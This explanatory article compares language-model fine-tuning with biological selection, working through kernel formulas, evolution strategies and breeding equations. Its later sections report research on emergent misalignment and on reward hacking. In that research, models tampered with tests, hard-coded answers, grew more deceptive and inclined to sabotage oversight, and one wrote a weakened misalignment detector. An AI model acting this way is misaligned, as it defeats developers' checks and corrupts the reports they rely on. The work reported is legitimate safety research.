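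A variance that is larger along the ridge than across it avoids this problem, and many refined versions of gradient descent fit the scheme this way. Adam does not fit it unmodified. Each of its steps depends on an average of squared gradients that includes the current one, whereas in the simulation the group's variance must be set before selection acts. Adam also adds a running average of past gradients to the step. Grimmer's altered version leaves the current gradient out of the scaling and uses the running average to increase the group's variance in the direction of that average, so selection acts more strongly along it.

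The population in this theorem need not exist. Grimmer says the division into groups is only bookkeeping, and a computer running the algorithm stores one mean and calculates one gradient at a time. Recovering the whole population would take many runs, each weighted by the fitness its lineage had accumulated. A single run corresponds to one randomly picked lineage with no rivals. It moves as selection would move that lineage, but it lacks the differential reproduction that Lewontin's principles require.

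### Earlier equivalences and the problem of separate lineages

Grimmer describes two earlier results of this kind. Whitelam and colleagues (2021) showed that random mutation of a neural network's weights approximates gradient descent with random noise. The program always accepts a mutation that lowers the loss. If a mutation raises the loss, the probability of accepting it falls exponentially with the size of the increase. Grimmer objects that this rule comes from statistical physics, where the equivalent of selection strength is an inverse temperature, and that biologists have no reason to model genetic drift as heat.

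Kucharavy and colleagues (2023) instead began with a model from population genetics, the Gillespie–Orr mutational landscape, and showed that in a limiting case it is equivalent to stochastic gradient descent, the version that uses random batches of examples. They also connected two known effects: populations with high mutation rates tend to settle where most mutations do little harm, even if fitness is higher elsewhere, and network training often ends in similarly flat regions of the loss. Grimmer objects that their result covers only the basic method, which treats all directions alike.

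Oliver Sourbut gave a simpler argument on the forum LessWrong. *Genes did misalignment first* cites it for the conditions under which the two processes would turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Sourbut assumes that the genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers and that a fixed function determines its fitness. Mutations are extremely small and equally likely in every direction. Each parent has two offspring, one of which becomes the next parent, and genomes never mix. Under these conditions, a mutation that raises fitness is as likely to occur as its opposite but more likely to survive. Mutations that leave fitness unchanged survive as often as their opposites, so they cancel out on average. The average surviving mutation therefore points along the fitness gradient.

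A critic replied that this is not an equivalence, because the step sizes and noise distribution differ from those of ordinary training. The critic also thought that a real population, even one that began in a tiny region of a network's loss landscape, would soon split into separate strands and so resemble a collection of gradient descent runs instead of a single one. The population in Sourbut's model can't split, because it has only one parent at a time. He also sketched a version with many mutants at once, but it assumes that genes eventually mix through the whole population, so that each mutation either spreads to everyone or disappears. He accepted that this assumption rules out the formation of species, which he regarded as a real difference from gradient descent that matters little for the analogy.

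The critic seems to be right about how an asexual population behaves, and Grimmer's theorem is compatible with the objection. In the theorem, each lineage separately follows its own local gradient, and only the sum of the lineages describes the population. The outcome can differ from that of a training run because a lineage stuck on a low peak loses ground to one that has found a higher peak, while a training run that reaches the low peak has no competitor to replace it.

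### Fine-tuning by evolution strategies

Evolution strategies, a family of optimization methods that dates from the 1960s, allow a direct comparison, because they can fine-tune a language model without calculating a gradient. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied one to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each round they made 30 copies of the model and added different random noise to every weight of each copy. They scored the copies on the task and rescaled the scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The new weights were

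θ_new = θ_old + α × (1/N) Σ Z_i ε_i

where N is the number of copies, ε_i is the noise in copy i, Z_i is its rescaled score and α is the step size. If there were only two copies, with scores of 1 and 0, the rescaled scores would be +1 and −1. The weights would move towards the noise in the successful copy and away from the noise in the other. The copies always chose their most probable next token, so differences in reward came only from differences in weights.

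This is closer to breeding than following a gradient is, because the variants are random and actually exist. It still differs from any breeding programme in that none of the 30 copies survives and all of them contribute to a single new parent, with those that score below average contributing negatively.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. They compared it with two policy gradient methods, PPO and GRPO, using the same number of training evaluations. The evolution strategy raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters from 10.0 percent to 60.5 percent, while the better version of GRPO raised it to 32.5 percent. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, started at 0.1 percent. GRPO raised it to at most 0.5 percent and the evolution strategy to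 14.4 percent. Such a model produces almost no correct answers for a policy gradient method to reward, but changing its weights can produce a model that finds more.

This advantage is disputed. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the same evolution strategy with a different implementation of GRPO. On Countdown, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 53.0 percent with the evolution strategy and 56.4 percent with GRPO, where Qiu and colleagues had reported 37.3 and 14.8 percent. GRPO was also ahead in all but one of the paper's other comparisons, usually by a few points. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found the evolution strategy slightly ahead on four tasks after 300 rounds. The ranking evidently depends on settings and implementation, but random mutation with selection can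 train a language model about as well as a policy gradient.

The two methods differ more in their side effects. Abdi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to roughly 10 percent below its best level. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 rounds, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. The team measured forgetting on only one test and used a population of 30, and a larger population would have made the updates less noisy.

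Hoy and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks in succession: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. They used 100 rounds of the evolution strategy per task, because 300 rounds clearly reduced performance on earlier tasks. The table gives their results after all four tasks. The distance is the square root of the summed squares of all the weight changes.

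| Measure | Base model | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved by the weights | 0 | 173.00 | 1.84 |
| Share of weights almost unchanged | – | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

Most of the extra distance is genetic drift in all but name. If the reward did not depend on the weights at all, the 30 random vectors would not cancel exactly, and each round would still move every weight a little at random. Hoy and colleagues show that the expected squared distance after T rounds would then be

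α²Td/N

where d is the number of weights. With their values (α = 0.00075, N = 30 and d about 4 billion), the formula gives a distance of 86.6 after 100 rounds and 173.2 after 400. They measured 87.28 and 173.00. Almost the whole movement was thus what chance alone would produce, and the part that improved the score was tiny by comparison. It was still enough to raise Countdown accuracy from about 20 to 75 percent in the first 100 rounds.

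The same theory explains two other observations. The weight changes made by the evolution strategy and by GRPO were nearly at right angles, as a random direction in a space of billions of dimensions would be to any other direction. When Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of the two final models in varying proportions, accuracy did not collapse at any mixture, which suggests that most of the random movement had little effect on these tasks.

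Selecting random variants differs from following a gradient in that it produces drift. In Grimmer's theorem, drift is the noise that one must add to gradient descent before the run counts as evolution. Drift probably also explains much of the forgetting, since large enough random changes damage abilities that the reward does not protect. When Hoy and colleagues moved the weights in a random direction, performance on the tests outside training fell much as it did along the evolution strategy's direction.

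However, a smaller change in the weights does not guarantee more sensible behaviour. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only for matching the length of the shortest correct answer. With little or no KL penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy, which had no KL penalty, produced none in four runs per setting. They suggest that an evolution strategy rewards the average performance of a whole neighbourhood of weight settings, so a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights earns little reward. They did not test this directly.

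### Which individuals the breeding comparison needs

An evolution strategy changes the same shared parameters as a policy gradient, and it also affects the model's responses to prompts it was not trained on. After Hoy and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train a model on Countdown and mathematics alone, its accuracy in chemistry rose from about 63 to 69 percent. GRPO produced little such transfer. Across the four tasks, training on one task with the evolution strategy changed the model's output on the other tasks, on average, 53 percent as much as on the trained task, compared with 23 percent for GRPO. These ratios varied widely between three repetitions.

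Parameter sharing therefore distinguishes selection among responses from every method that learns by changing weights. Those methods include evolutionary ones, so sharing doesn't distinguish gradient descent from evolution. In biology, selection on one trait can also change others, and biologists model this with Lande's equation, a version of the breeder's equation for correlated traits.

Someone who defends the breeding comparison can accept this and treat weight settings as the individuals. The base model is then a single individual, so its behaviours are not the standing variation that the everyday version of the comparison needs. The different answers it might give to a prompt are like the different things one wolf might do when it meets a stranger. Selection would require other models with different weights. In an evolution strategy, the 30 variants appear only after training has begun,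 and the program generates new ones in every round, so they are all new mutations rather than standing variation.

The equivalence theorems therefore don't support the prediction that a survey of the base model's responses would show what fine-tuning can produce. That prediction comes from treating fine-tuning as selection among responses, which is exact only when each response has its own parameter. A survey could still be informative if fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model still behaves much as before. Whether the model does so depends on how much an update for one prompt changes its answers to others.

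## How an update on one input changes the answers to others

For a small enough training step, a short formula gives the effect of a change made for one input on the answer to another.

### The effect of a single step

Let z(x) be the model's logits for an input x, and let g(x) be the gradient of the loss with respect to those logits. When a model learns to imitate an example, g(x) is normally the model's error at x, meaning its predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, that answer's entry in g(x) is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

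Let J(x) be the table of rates at which each logit at x changes with each weight. By the chain rule, a gradient step of size η on input x changes the weights by

Δθ = −η J(x)ᵀ g(x)

Now take another input, x′, that was not part of the training step. If the step is small, the logits at x′ change by about J(x′)Δθ, so

Δz(x′) ≈ −η J(x′) J(x)ᵀ g(x) = −η K(x′, x) g(x)

The product K(x′, x) = J(x′)J(x)ᵀ is the empirical neural tangent kernel. For a model with one output, it is the inner product of the output's gradients at x′ and x, which is found by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. A weight that affects the output on only one of the two inputs contributes nothing to the sum. A step on x moves both outputs in the same direction if the kernel is positive and in opposite directions if it is negative.

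*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives the log-probability version of the formula, which subtracts the logits' probability-weighted average change from each logit's change. The formula omits terms that shrink with the square of the step size.

A small model illustrates the formula. It answers yes or no and has three weights, one for each feature of the input, which all start at zero. Input x has the features (1, 1, 0) and input x′ has (1, 0, 1), so only the first feature is nonzero in both. The logit for "yes" is the sum of each weight times its feature, so with zero weights the probability of "yes" is 0.50 for both inputs.

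Suppose the developers train this model on x alone, with "yes" as the correct answer. The error is −0.5, so one step of size 1 changes the weights to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The logit at x becomes 1, a probability of 0.73. The logit at x′ becomes 0.5, a probability of 0.62, although x′ was not in the training. The kernel values K(x, x) = 2 and K(x′, x) = 1, each multiplied by the step size and by 0.5, give the same logits. In a lookup table, the two inputs would share no features, so K(x′, x) would be zero and the probability at x′ would stay at 0.50.

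The gradient update made "yes" more likely relative to "no" as an answer to x′, even though no answer to x′ received a score. A replicator update could not do this, because it changes the frequencies of the answers to x′ only if they differ in fitness.

### Which answers a language model treats as similar

For a language model, the input is the prompt plus the answer so far. The kernel for a pair of inputs has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10 billion entries per pair. Researchers therefore simplify the calculation. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, applies the formula only to the first token of the answer.

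Ren and Sutherland first demonstrated the effect on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A training step on a picture of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for similar-looking pictures of a 9, but hardly changed the predictions for pictures that looked different. These small effects added up over training, and the network gave noticeably more probability to "9" than to most other wrong digits for pictures of a 4.

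They then fine-tuned language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters to imitate the preferred answers to 5,000 prompts. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability the models assigned to other answers to 500 of those prompts. Rephrasings of the preferred answers and answers that the dataset marked as worse became more probable at first, then less probable later in training. Strings of random words became less probable from the start.

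Two pressures explain this pattern. Training on an answer raises the probability of similar answers through the kernel, but it also lowers the probability of every other answer, including the similar ones, because probabilities must add up to one. As the model learns the preferred answer, its error shrinks and the upward pressure on similar answers weakens until the downward pressure is stronger. Random words are so unlike the preferred answer that they get almost no upward pressure throughout training.

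When the training set contained questions A and B, the model became steadily more likely throughout fine-tuning to give B's answer to question A. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why fine-tuning can strengthen hallucinations in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases that belong to another.

A person can't easily guess which answers a model will treat as similar. In these experiments, all the answers ChatGPT wrote strongly affected one another, even when their meanings had little in common. A developer who sorted prompts and answers by topic would have missed this connection. Ren and Sutherland suspect the cause is phrases that ChatGPT uses often.

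### Reinforcement learning and the loss of diversity

The formula so far assumes that someone supplies the answer. Ren and Sutherland caution that their analysis does not directly cover methods such as PPO, in which the model generates its own answers during training. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives a version that does:

Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ η × average of [r̂ T K(x′, x) d]

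The average is over the training prompts and the responses that the model samples, with the contributions of all tokens in a response added together. The reward after the KL penalty is r̂. In the list d, the sampled token's entry is 1 minus its probability, and every other token's entry is minus its probability. T subtracts the average change, as before. The sampled token takes the place of the correct answer, and the reward sets the size and direction of the update.

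Tomihari then splits the kernel in two. A language model's last layer multiplies a list of numbers φ(x), its internal description of the input, by a matrix W to get the logits. If D(x) is the table of rates at which φ(x) changes with the weights of the earlier layers, then

K(x′, x) = (φ(x′) · φ(x)) I + W D(x′) D(x)ᵀ Wᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The term with I is the representation part, which comes from changing W. The rest is the gradient part, which comes from changing the layers that compute φ.

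The representation part multiplies the push by a single number, so it can vary the push's strength from one input to another but cannot adapt its content. Suppose a model samples "Sure" as the first word of an answer and gets a high reward. The representation part then raises "Sure" in every other context whose φ has a positive inner product with the φ of this context. Tomihari proves that if none of these inner products are negative, the sampled token gains the most from this part in every other context.

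Negative inner products seem to be rare. Tomihari took two models after supervised fine-tuning and compared each model's internal descriptions of 500 prompts, which are lists of numbers, by cosine similarity. This is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. It averaged 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B, with a minimum of 0.25, and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B, with a minimum of 0.04. If two descriptions have the same length and a cosine of 0.61, a last-layer update on one prompt changes the output for the other by 61 percent as much as it changes its own. The gradient part may add to this effect or counteract it.

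Tomihari uses this to explain why reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied. A model mostly samples tokens that were already probable. Rewarding them raises their probability, and the representation part raises it in other contexts too.

To test the explanation, Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO. The entropy of the first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell with every pass through the data, and the answers became more alike in meaning and style. Entropy was 1.52 after one pass over only the high-reward data and 2.44 after one pass over the low-reward data. The GRPO model's lead over the supervised model also shrank when the comparison used the best of several samples from each, as expected if part of the gain came from concentrating probability on good answers the supervised model could already give.

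The experiment does not show how much of the lost variety is due to the representation part. The table model, which has no shared features, also favours common responses under an ordinary gradient. The argument applies most directly to positive rewards. When a response scores below its group's average, GRPO lowers its probability, and the representation part then lowers the probability of that response's tokens in other contexts too. Shared features do explain how a loss of variety can spread to prompts the model was not trained on.

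Another of Tomihari's experiments suggests that the representation part of the kernel is of little use by itself. Training only the last layer leaves just this part, and one pass of this training hardly improved the reward. Most of the improvement came once the earlier layers could change too, so it depended on the part of the kernel that can treat different contexts differently.

### The squeezing effect

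Training often lowers the probability of a bad response. The lost probability often goes to whichever response was already the most probable, rather than to better responses or to all the others in proportion.

This happens even in the table model. Suppose an ordinary gradient step of size s pushes down the response y. Its logit falls by s(1 − π(y)), and the logit of every other response y′ rises by sπ(y′). The new probability of y′ is therefore proportional to

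π(y′) × exp(sπ(y′))

so the more probable a response already is, the larger the factor it gets. The table shows the effect on four answers to "What is 17 × 24?" when a step of size 1 pushes down "428". The last column shows what would happen if a filter simply removed "428".

| Response | Before | After the push | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "398" | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| "408" (correct) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
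| "418" | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.091 |
| "428" | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 |

The step was meant to discourage one wrong answer, "428", but it made another wrong answer, "398", more probable and the correct answer less probable. The probability of "428" was only 0.01 before the step, so nearly all of the 0.10 that "398" gained came from the two other answers, which the step did not target. By contrast, a breeder who culls one type of animal does not change the proportions among the others.

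Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a softmax on top of fixed features, they prove that when a step pushes down one response, that response always becomes less probable and the most probable of the others always becomes more probable. If all the responses start out equally probable, the others gain equally, but if one response dominates, as is common in a pretrained model, the rest tend to become less probable. The effect is strongest when the response being pushed down was already improbable.

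Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers without a reward model, pushing the probability of the better answer up and that of the worse one down. The pairs usually come from people or from another model, so both answers may be improbable under the model being trained. Earlier researchers had noticed that DPO often makes even the better answer less probable. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the better answers, the worse answers and the rephrasings of both all lost probability.

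Ren and Sutherland tracked the tokens that the model considered most likely at each position to find where the probability had gone. The log-probability of this sequence rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. By comparison, the log-probability of the preferred answers had risen from −130 to −90 when the model was trained to imitate them. No rater had chosen the most likely tokens, and they need not form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland think this may be why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after DPO.

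To weaken the squeezing, they trained the model to imitate the worse answers as well as the better ones before DPO. The worse answers were then no longer improbable when DPO began to lower their probability, so the squeezing was weaker. Before DPO, this model's answers won 47 percent of comparisons with those of the ordinarily trained model, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four passes of DPO, they won 69 percent with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 percent with Claude 3. The result supports the squeezing explanation, because without it there would be little reason to train the model on worse answers.

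A policy gradient should cause less squeezing, since the model trains on responses it generates itself and rarely samples an improbable one. Ren and Sutherland note that PPO's loss avoids large downward pushes on improbable responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, likewise attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", bad answers that the model already rejects, rather than to preference training as such. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the analysis to GRPO and argues that people have underestimated the influence of downward pushes in general.

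### Side effects in breeding

Breeding has side effects too, and Lande's equation, which the geneticist Russell Lande published in 1979, gives their size. It starts from the breeder's equation, R = h²S. Because h² is the heritable variance of a trait divided by its total variance, one can also write the response as the heritable variance multiplied by S divided by the total variance. The latter quotient is the selection gradient β, which measures how steeply relative fitness rises with the trait. For several traits at once, the formula becomes

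Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ lists the change in each trait's average from one generation to the next, and β lists the selection gradients. The matrix G has the heritable variance of each trait on its diagonal and the heritable covariances between traits elsewhere. Two traits covary when the same genes affect both, or when alleles for one tend to occur in the same animals as alleles for the other. Dividing their covariance by the product of their heritable standard deviations gives their genetic correlation.

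Suppose two traits each have a heritable variance of 1 and a genetic correlation of 0.5, and the breeder selects only for one of them, with a gradient of 0.4:

G = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], β = (0.4, 0), Δz̄ = (0.4, 0.2)

The trait that the breeder ignored changes half as much as the one the breeder selected.

The best-known example is the farm-fox experiment, which the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959. He bred silver foxes from a fur farm, selecting those that behaved most calmly towards people. Over the following decades, he and Lyudmila Trut reported foxes that wagged their tails and sought human company. Some also had floppy ears, curled tails or white patches, although nobody had selected for these. Many biologists concluded that selection for tameness also produces a set of other traits.

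Lord, Larson, Coppinger and Karlsson disputed this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island, where farmers had bred foxes since the nineteenth century, and found evidence of friendly and white-spotted foxes there decades before Belyaev began. At least some of the supposed side effects therefore existed before his experiment. Chance can also make such a trait common in a small breeding population, without any genetic correlation. Lord and colleagues accept that selection changed the foxes' behaviour. Their criticism makes the foxes a poor example of genetic correlation, but breeders routinely measure such correlations in livestock. Lande's equation does not depend on the foxes either.

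### How the two matrices differ

Lande's equation and the kernel formula have the same form, in which a matrix spreads a push on one quantity to others. In the yes/no model, the kernel for the two inputs is [[2, 1], [1, 2]], twice the matrix G in the example above. In both cases, pushing one quantity moves the other half as far.

The resemblance goes deeper if one treats whole weight settings as the individuals. Imagine a population of networks made by adding small independent noise of variance σ² to every weight of the current model, and count the logit at each input as a trait. A network whose weights differ by ε has logits that differ by about J(x)ε. Across the population, the covariance between the logits at x′ and x is therefore

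J(x′) (σ²I) J(x)ᵀ = σ² K(x′, x)

For this imaginary population, G is therefore the kernel times a constant, and the variance takes the place of the step size, as in Grimmer's theorem. Selection acting through the covariance term of the Price equation would spread a change to other inputs just as a gradient step does.

G depends on the genetic variation in a population, so it can differ between populations of the same species. If all the foxes had the same alleles, G would be zero and selection could not change any trait. A single network in training has no such variation, yet its kernel is not zero, because the kernel depends only on the current weights and the two inputs. Anyone with the weights can calculate the kernel for a pair of prompts, whereas a breeder has to estimate G from the resemblance between relatives.

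Side effects can be corrected in both cases. In the two-trait example, a breeder who wants the other trait to stay the same can select against it with a gradient of −0.2. The trait being bred for then changes by 0.3, a quarter less than without the correction, and the other trait doesn't change. In the yes/no model, the developers can add a push at x′ that is half as strong as the one at x and in the opposite direction. The logit at x′ then stays at zero, and the logit at x rises by 0.75 instead of 1, which is also a quarter less.

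The correction works only for inputs that the developers think to include. A breeder can inspect an animal and list most of the traits that matter, but a language model has an output for every possible prompt, which is too many to list. Some effects also appear on prompts with no obvious relation to the training data. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general.

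### When the kernel itself changes

The kernel formula describes one small step. Predicting a whole training run from the base model would require the kernel to stay nearly constant throughout. The fine-tuned model would then be close to its linearised version:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

where f₀ and θ₀ are the base model's output and weights. In that case, a developer could calculate the result of fine-tuning from the base model's gradients and the training data, without doing the training.

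A model with two weights shows how linearisation can fail. Let its output be u × v × x, with u = v = x = 1. The gradient with respect to the weights is (v, u), so the kernel is u² + v² = 2. If training raises both weights to 2, the linearised model gives an output of 3, but the true output is 4. The kernel has grown to 8, so an error of the same size now moves the output four times as far as at the start.

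Networks with extremely wide layers avoid this problem because each weight barely has to change. Ren and Sutherland think a constant kernel may be too strong an assumption for fine-tuning language models. They need only assume that training on an input keeps affecting the same other inputs relatively strongly, even if the sizes of the effects change. In their digit network, the kernel changed a lot early in training, but the ranking of how strongly digits affected one another soon settled. Ren adds that the way networks of ordinary width learn new features is hard to describe with kernel theory.

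Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, examine when the linear approximation holds. They say that fine-tuning is not always close to linear, and they cite earlier work by Malladi and colleagues in which some fine-tuning tasks did not behave as the kernel predicts. They make fine-tuning more linear by adding a penalty to the loss, equal to λ/2 times the squared distance between the current weights and the pretrained ones. They prove upper limits on how far the weights can move and how far the fine-tuned model can get from its linearised version. The limit on the weights' movement grows in proportion to training time without the penalty, but levels off with it.

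They tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. On a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced how far the weights moved from 0.96 to 0.35. It also reduced the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearised models from 1.47 to 1.12, while accuracy stayed at about 80 percent. Raising λ to 50 reduced the gap only slightly more, to 1.06, and lowered accuracy to 75 percent.

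These results only moderately support the linear approximation. The strongest penalty reduced the weights' movement by 71 percent but the gap by only 28 percent. On a test that asked whether film reviews were positive, the gap was 2.79 without a penalty, rose to 3.40 with a weak one and fell to 1.71 with the strongest. The proofs also assume a squared loss and plain gradient descent, which the experiments did not use. Both tests have only two possible answers.

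Lande's equation has a similar weakness, because G, like h², goes out of date as selection proceeds. For fine-tuning, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between the two models, but this bound grows with training time even when the penalty keeps the weights close to their starting values. The base model's kernel therefore guarantees less about the result of a longer run.

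## What narrow fine-tuning does to behaviour in general

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already trained as an assistant, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the effect appeared in 20 percent of answers to eight questions the team had selected and 6 percent of answers to 48 questions it had preregistered. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that such a model can still refuse a directly harmful request while giving harmful answers to open-ended questions, so it has not simply lost its ability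 to refuse.

In the control, the user asks for insecure code for a computer security course, and the code in the answers is nearly the same. Fine-tuning on this version caused hardly any misalignment outside coding. The wider change therefore depends on the request as well as the code.

This control may not work in smaller models. Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on both datasets and had another model judge 400 answers from each version. The version trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and the security-course version 4.5 to 8.0 percent, so the order was, if anything, reversed. A more sensitive measure, the effect of the first training step on the probability of misaligned answers, was only about 7 percent higher for the insecure code, and a step on ordinary, harmless chat had a larger effect than either.

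### Bad advice in other fields

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment to advice. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in a single field made it misaligned on a test of 44 varied questions, while correct answers had no such effect. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Mixing in correct answers reduced the effect, but the model still became mildly misaligned when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, whereas with code three quarters of the examples had to be bad.

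A model instructed to be wrong had written the answers in these datasets, so a model trained to imitate them might have learned more than the errors. Wang and colleagues therefore tried reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons in text before answering, produced its own responses, and a grader gave higher scores to wrong ones. One score per response carries far less information than a written example, but the model still became misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

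Reinforcement learning had a stronger effect on a version of o3-mini without safety training, although safety training had made little difference when GPT-4o was trained to imitate examples. Wang and colleagues think the starting model may matter more when it generates its own training responses. This would resemble selective breeding, which can only act on the variants that occur.

The change was easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment of the insecure-code model to 0.1 percent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution about such quick reversals. The researchers alternated risky and safe financial advice while training a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and even protect the model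 against the next round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again when the risky advice returned. Emergent misalignment did appear in their experiments, and their result does not refute OpenAI's, which came from a different model and different data. But it does show that an effect of answer length can look like a change of character.

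### Why the general change is easier to learn than the narrow one

Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Wang and colleagues report that this work included models with as few as half a billion parameters, and that a model with 14 billion gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time while 99 percent of its answers remained coherent. Training a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix was enough to produce the misalignment. Such an adapter can add only one fixed direction to the output of one layer, in an amount that varies with the input, so it cannot change each response independently, as a table with a separate entry for every response could.

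A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and change in no other way. Soligo and colleagues looked for such narrow solutions by training with a KL penalty, which discourages changes in other behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarise this work in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* as showing that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of both efficiency and stability.

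The yes/no model with three weights shows why a narrow change in behaviour can require a larger change in the weights. Its inputs were x, with features (1, 1, 0), and x′, with features (1, 0, 1). The shortest weight change that raises the logit at x to 1 is (1/2, 1/2, 0), which has a length of 0.71 and also raises the logit at x′ to 0.5. The shortest change that does this while keeping the logit at x′ at zero is (1/3, 2/3, −1/3), with a length of 0.82. This narrow solution is about 15 percent longer because it has to cancel the shared feature's effect on x′. Gradient descent on x alone never finds it, because the loss doesn't include x′.

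Zhang and colleagues tested whether an ordinary training run might reach a narrow solution by luck. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice using several step-size schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the step size to move the weights away from their current position. They looked for any run that had learned the advice at least as well as another but scored better on general questions. The differences they found shrank towards zero as they added more test questions. They tested only one model and one dataset, and all the runs used LoRA.

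They also compared the model's internal activity on prompts before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had shifted the activity on training prompts and test prompts in similar directions. Measured at the last token of each prompt, the shifts were more alike where the activity on the two kinds of prompt had overlapped more before fine-tuning. The kernel formula gives reason to expect this pattern after a single step, and here it appears over whole training runs.

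### Cheating on real coding tasks

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote or chose the bad answers. In reinforcement learning, a model can produce bad answers itself through reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the tests that check its code.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) examined the consequences in a model that was given information about ways to cheat, then trained in real coding environments from Claude's development. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, misalignment rose sharply on every evaluation at the point where the model learned to cheat. The Decoder reports that when the researchers asked the model to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on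 human preferences only partly solved the problem, because the model then behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming. Like a breeder's correction for side effects, this training evidently did not generalise far enough beyond the cases it covered.

Other studies agree in part. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that misalignment rose when reward hacking began, and that it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found no broad misalignment in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. The model scored zero on their main test, but it did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. How far learning to cheat affects other behaviour seems to depend on the model, the tasks and the test questions.

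### The same responses under a different prompt

In October 2025, two teams published a method called inoculation prompting, which extends the logic of the security-course control. Developers leave the training responses unchanged but add an instruction to the prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour. They remove the instruction when they use the model.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on solutions to programming problems. Every solution cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one test case in the prompt. Trained with ordinary prompts, the model learned to cheat. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that worked only on the given test case, the model cheated less and solved more problems properly in tests without that instruction. With two of the four such instructions, it solved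 more problems than before training. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating examples. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

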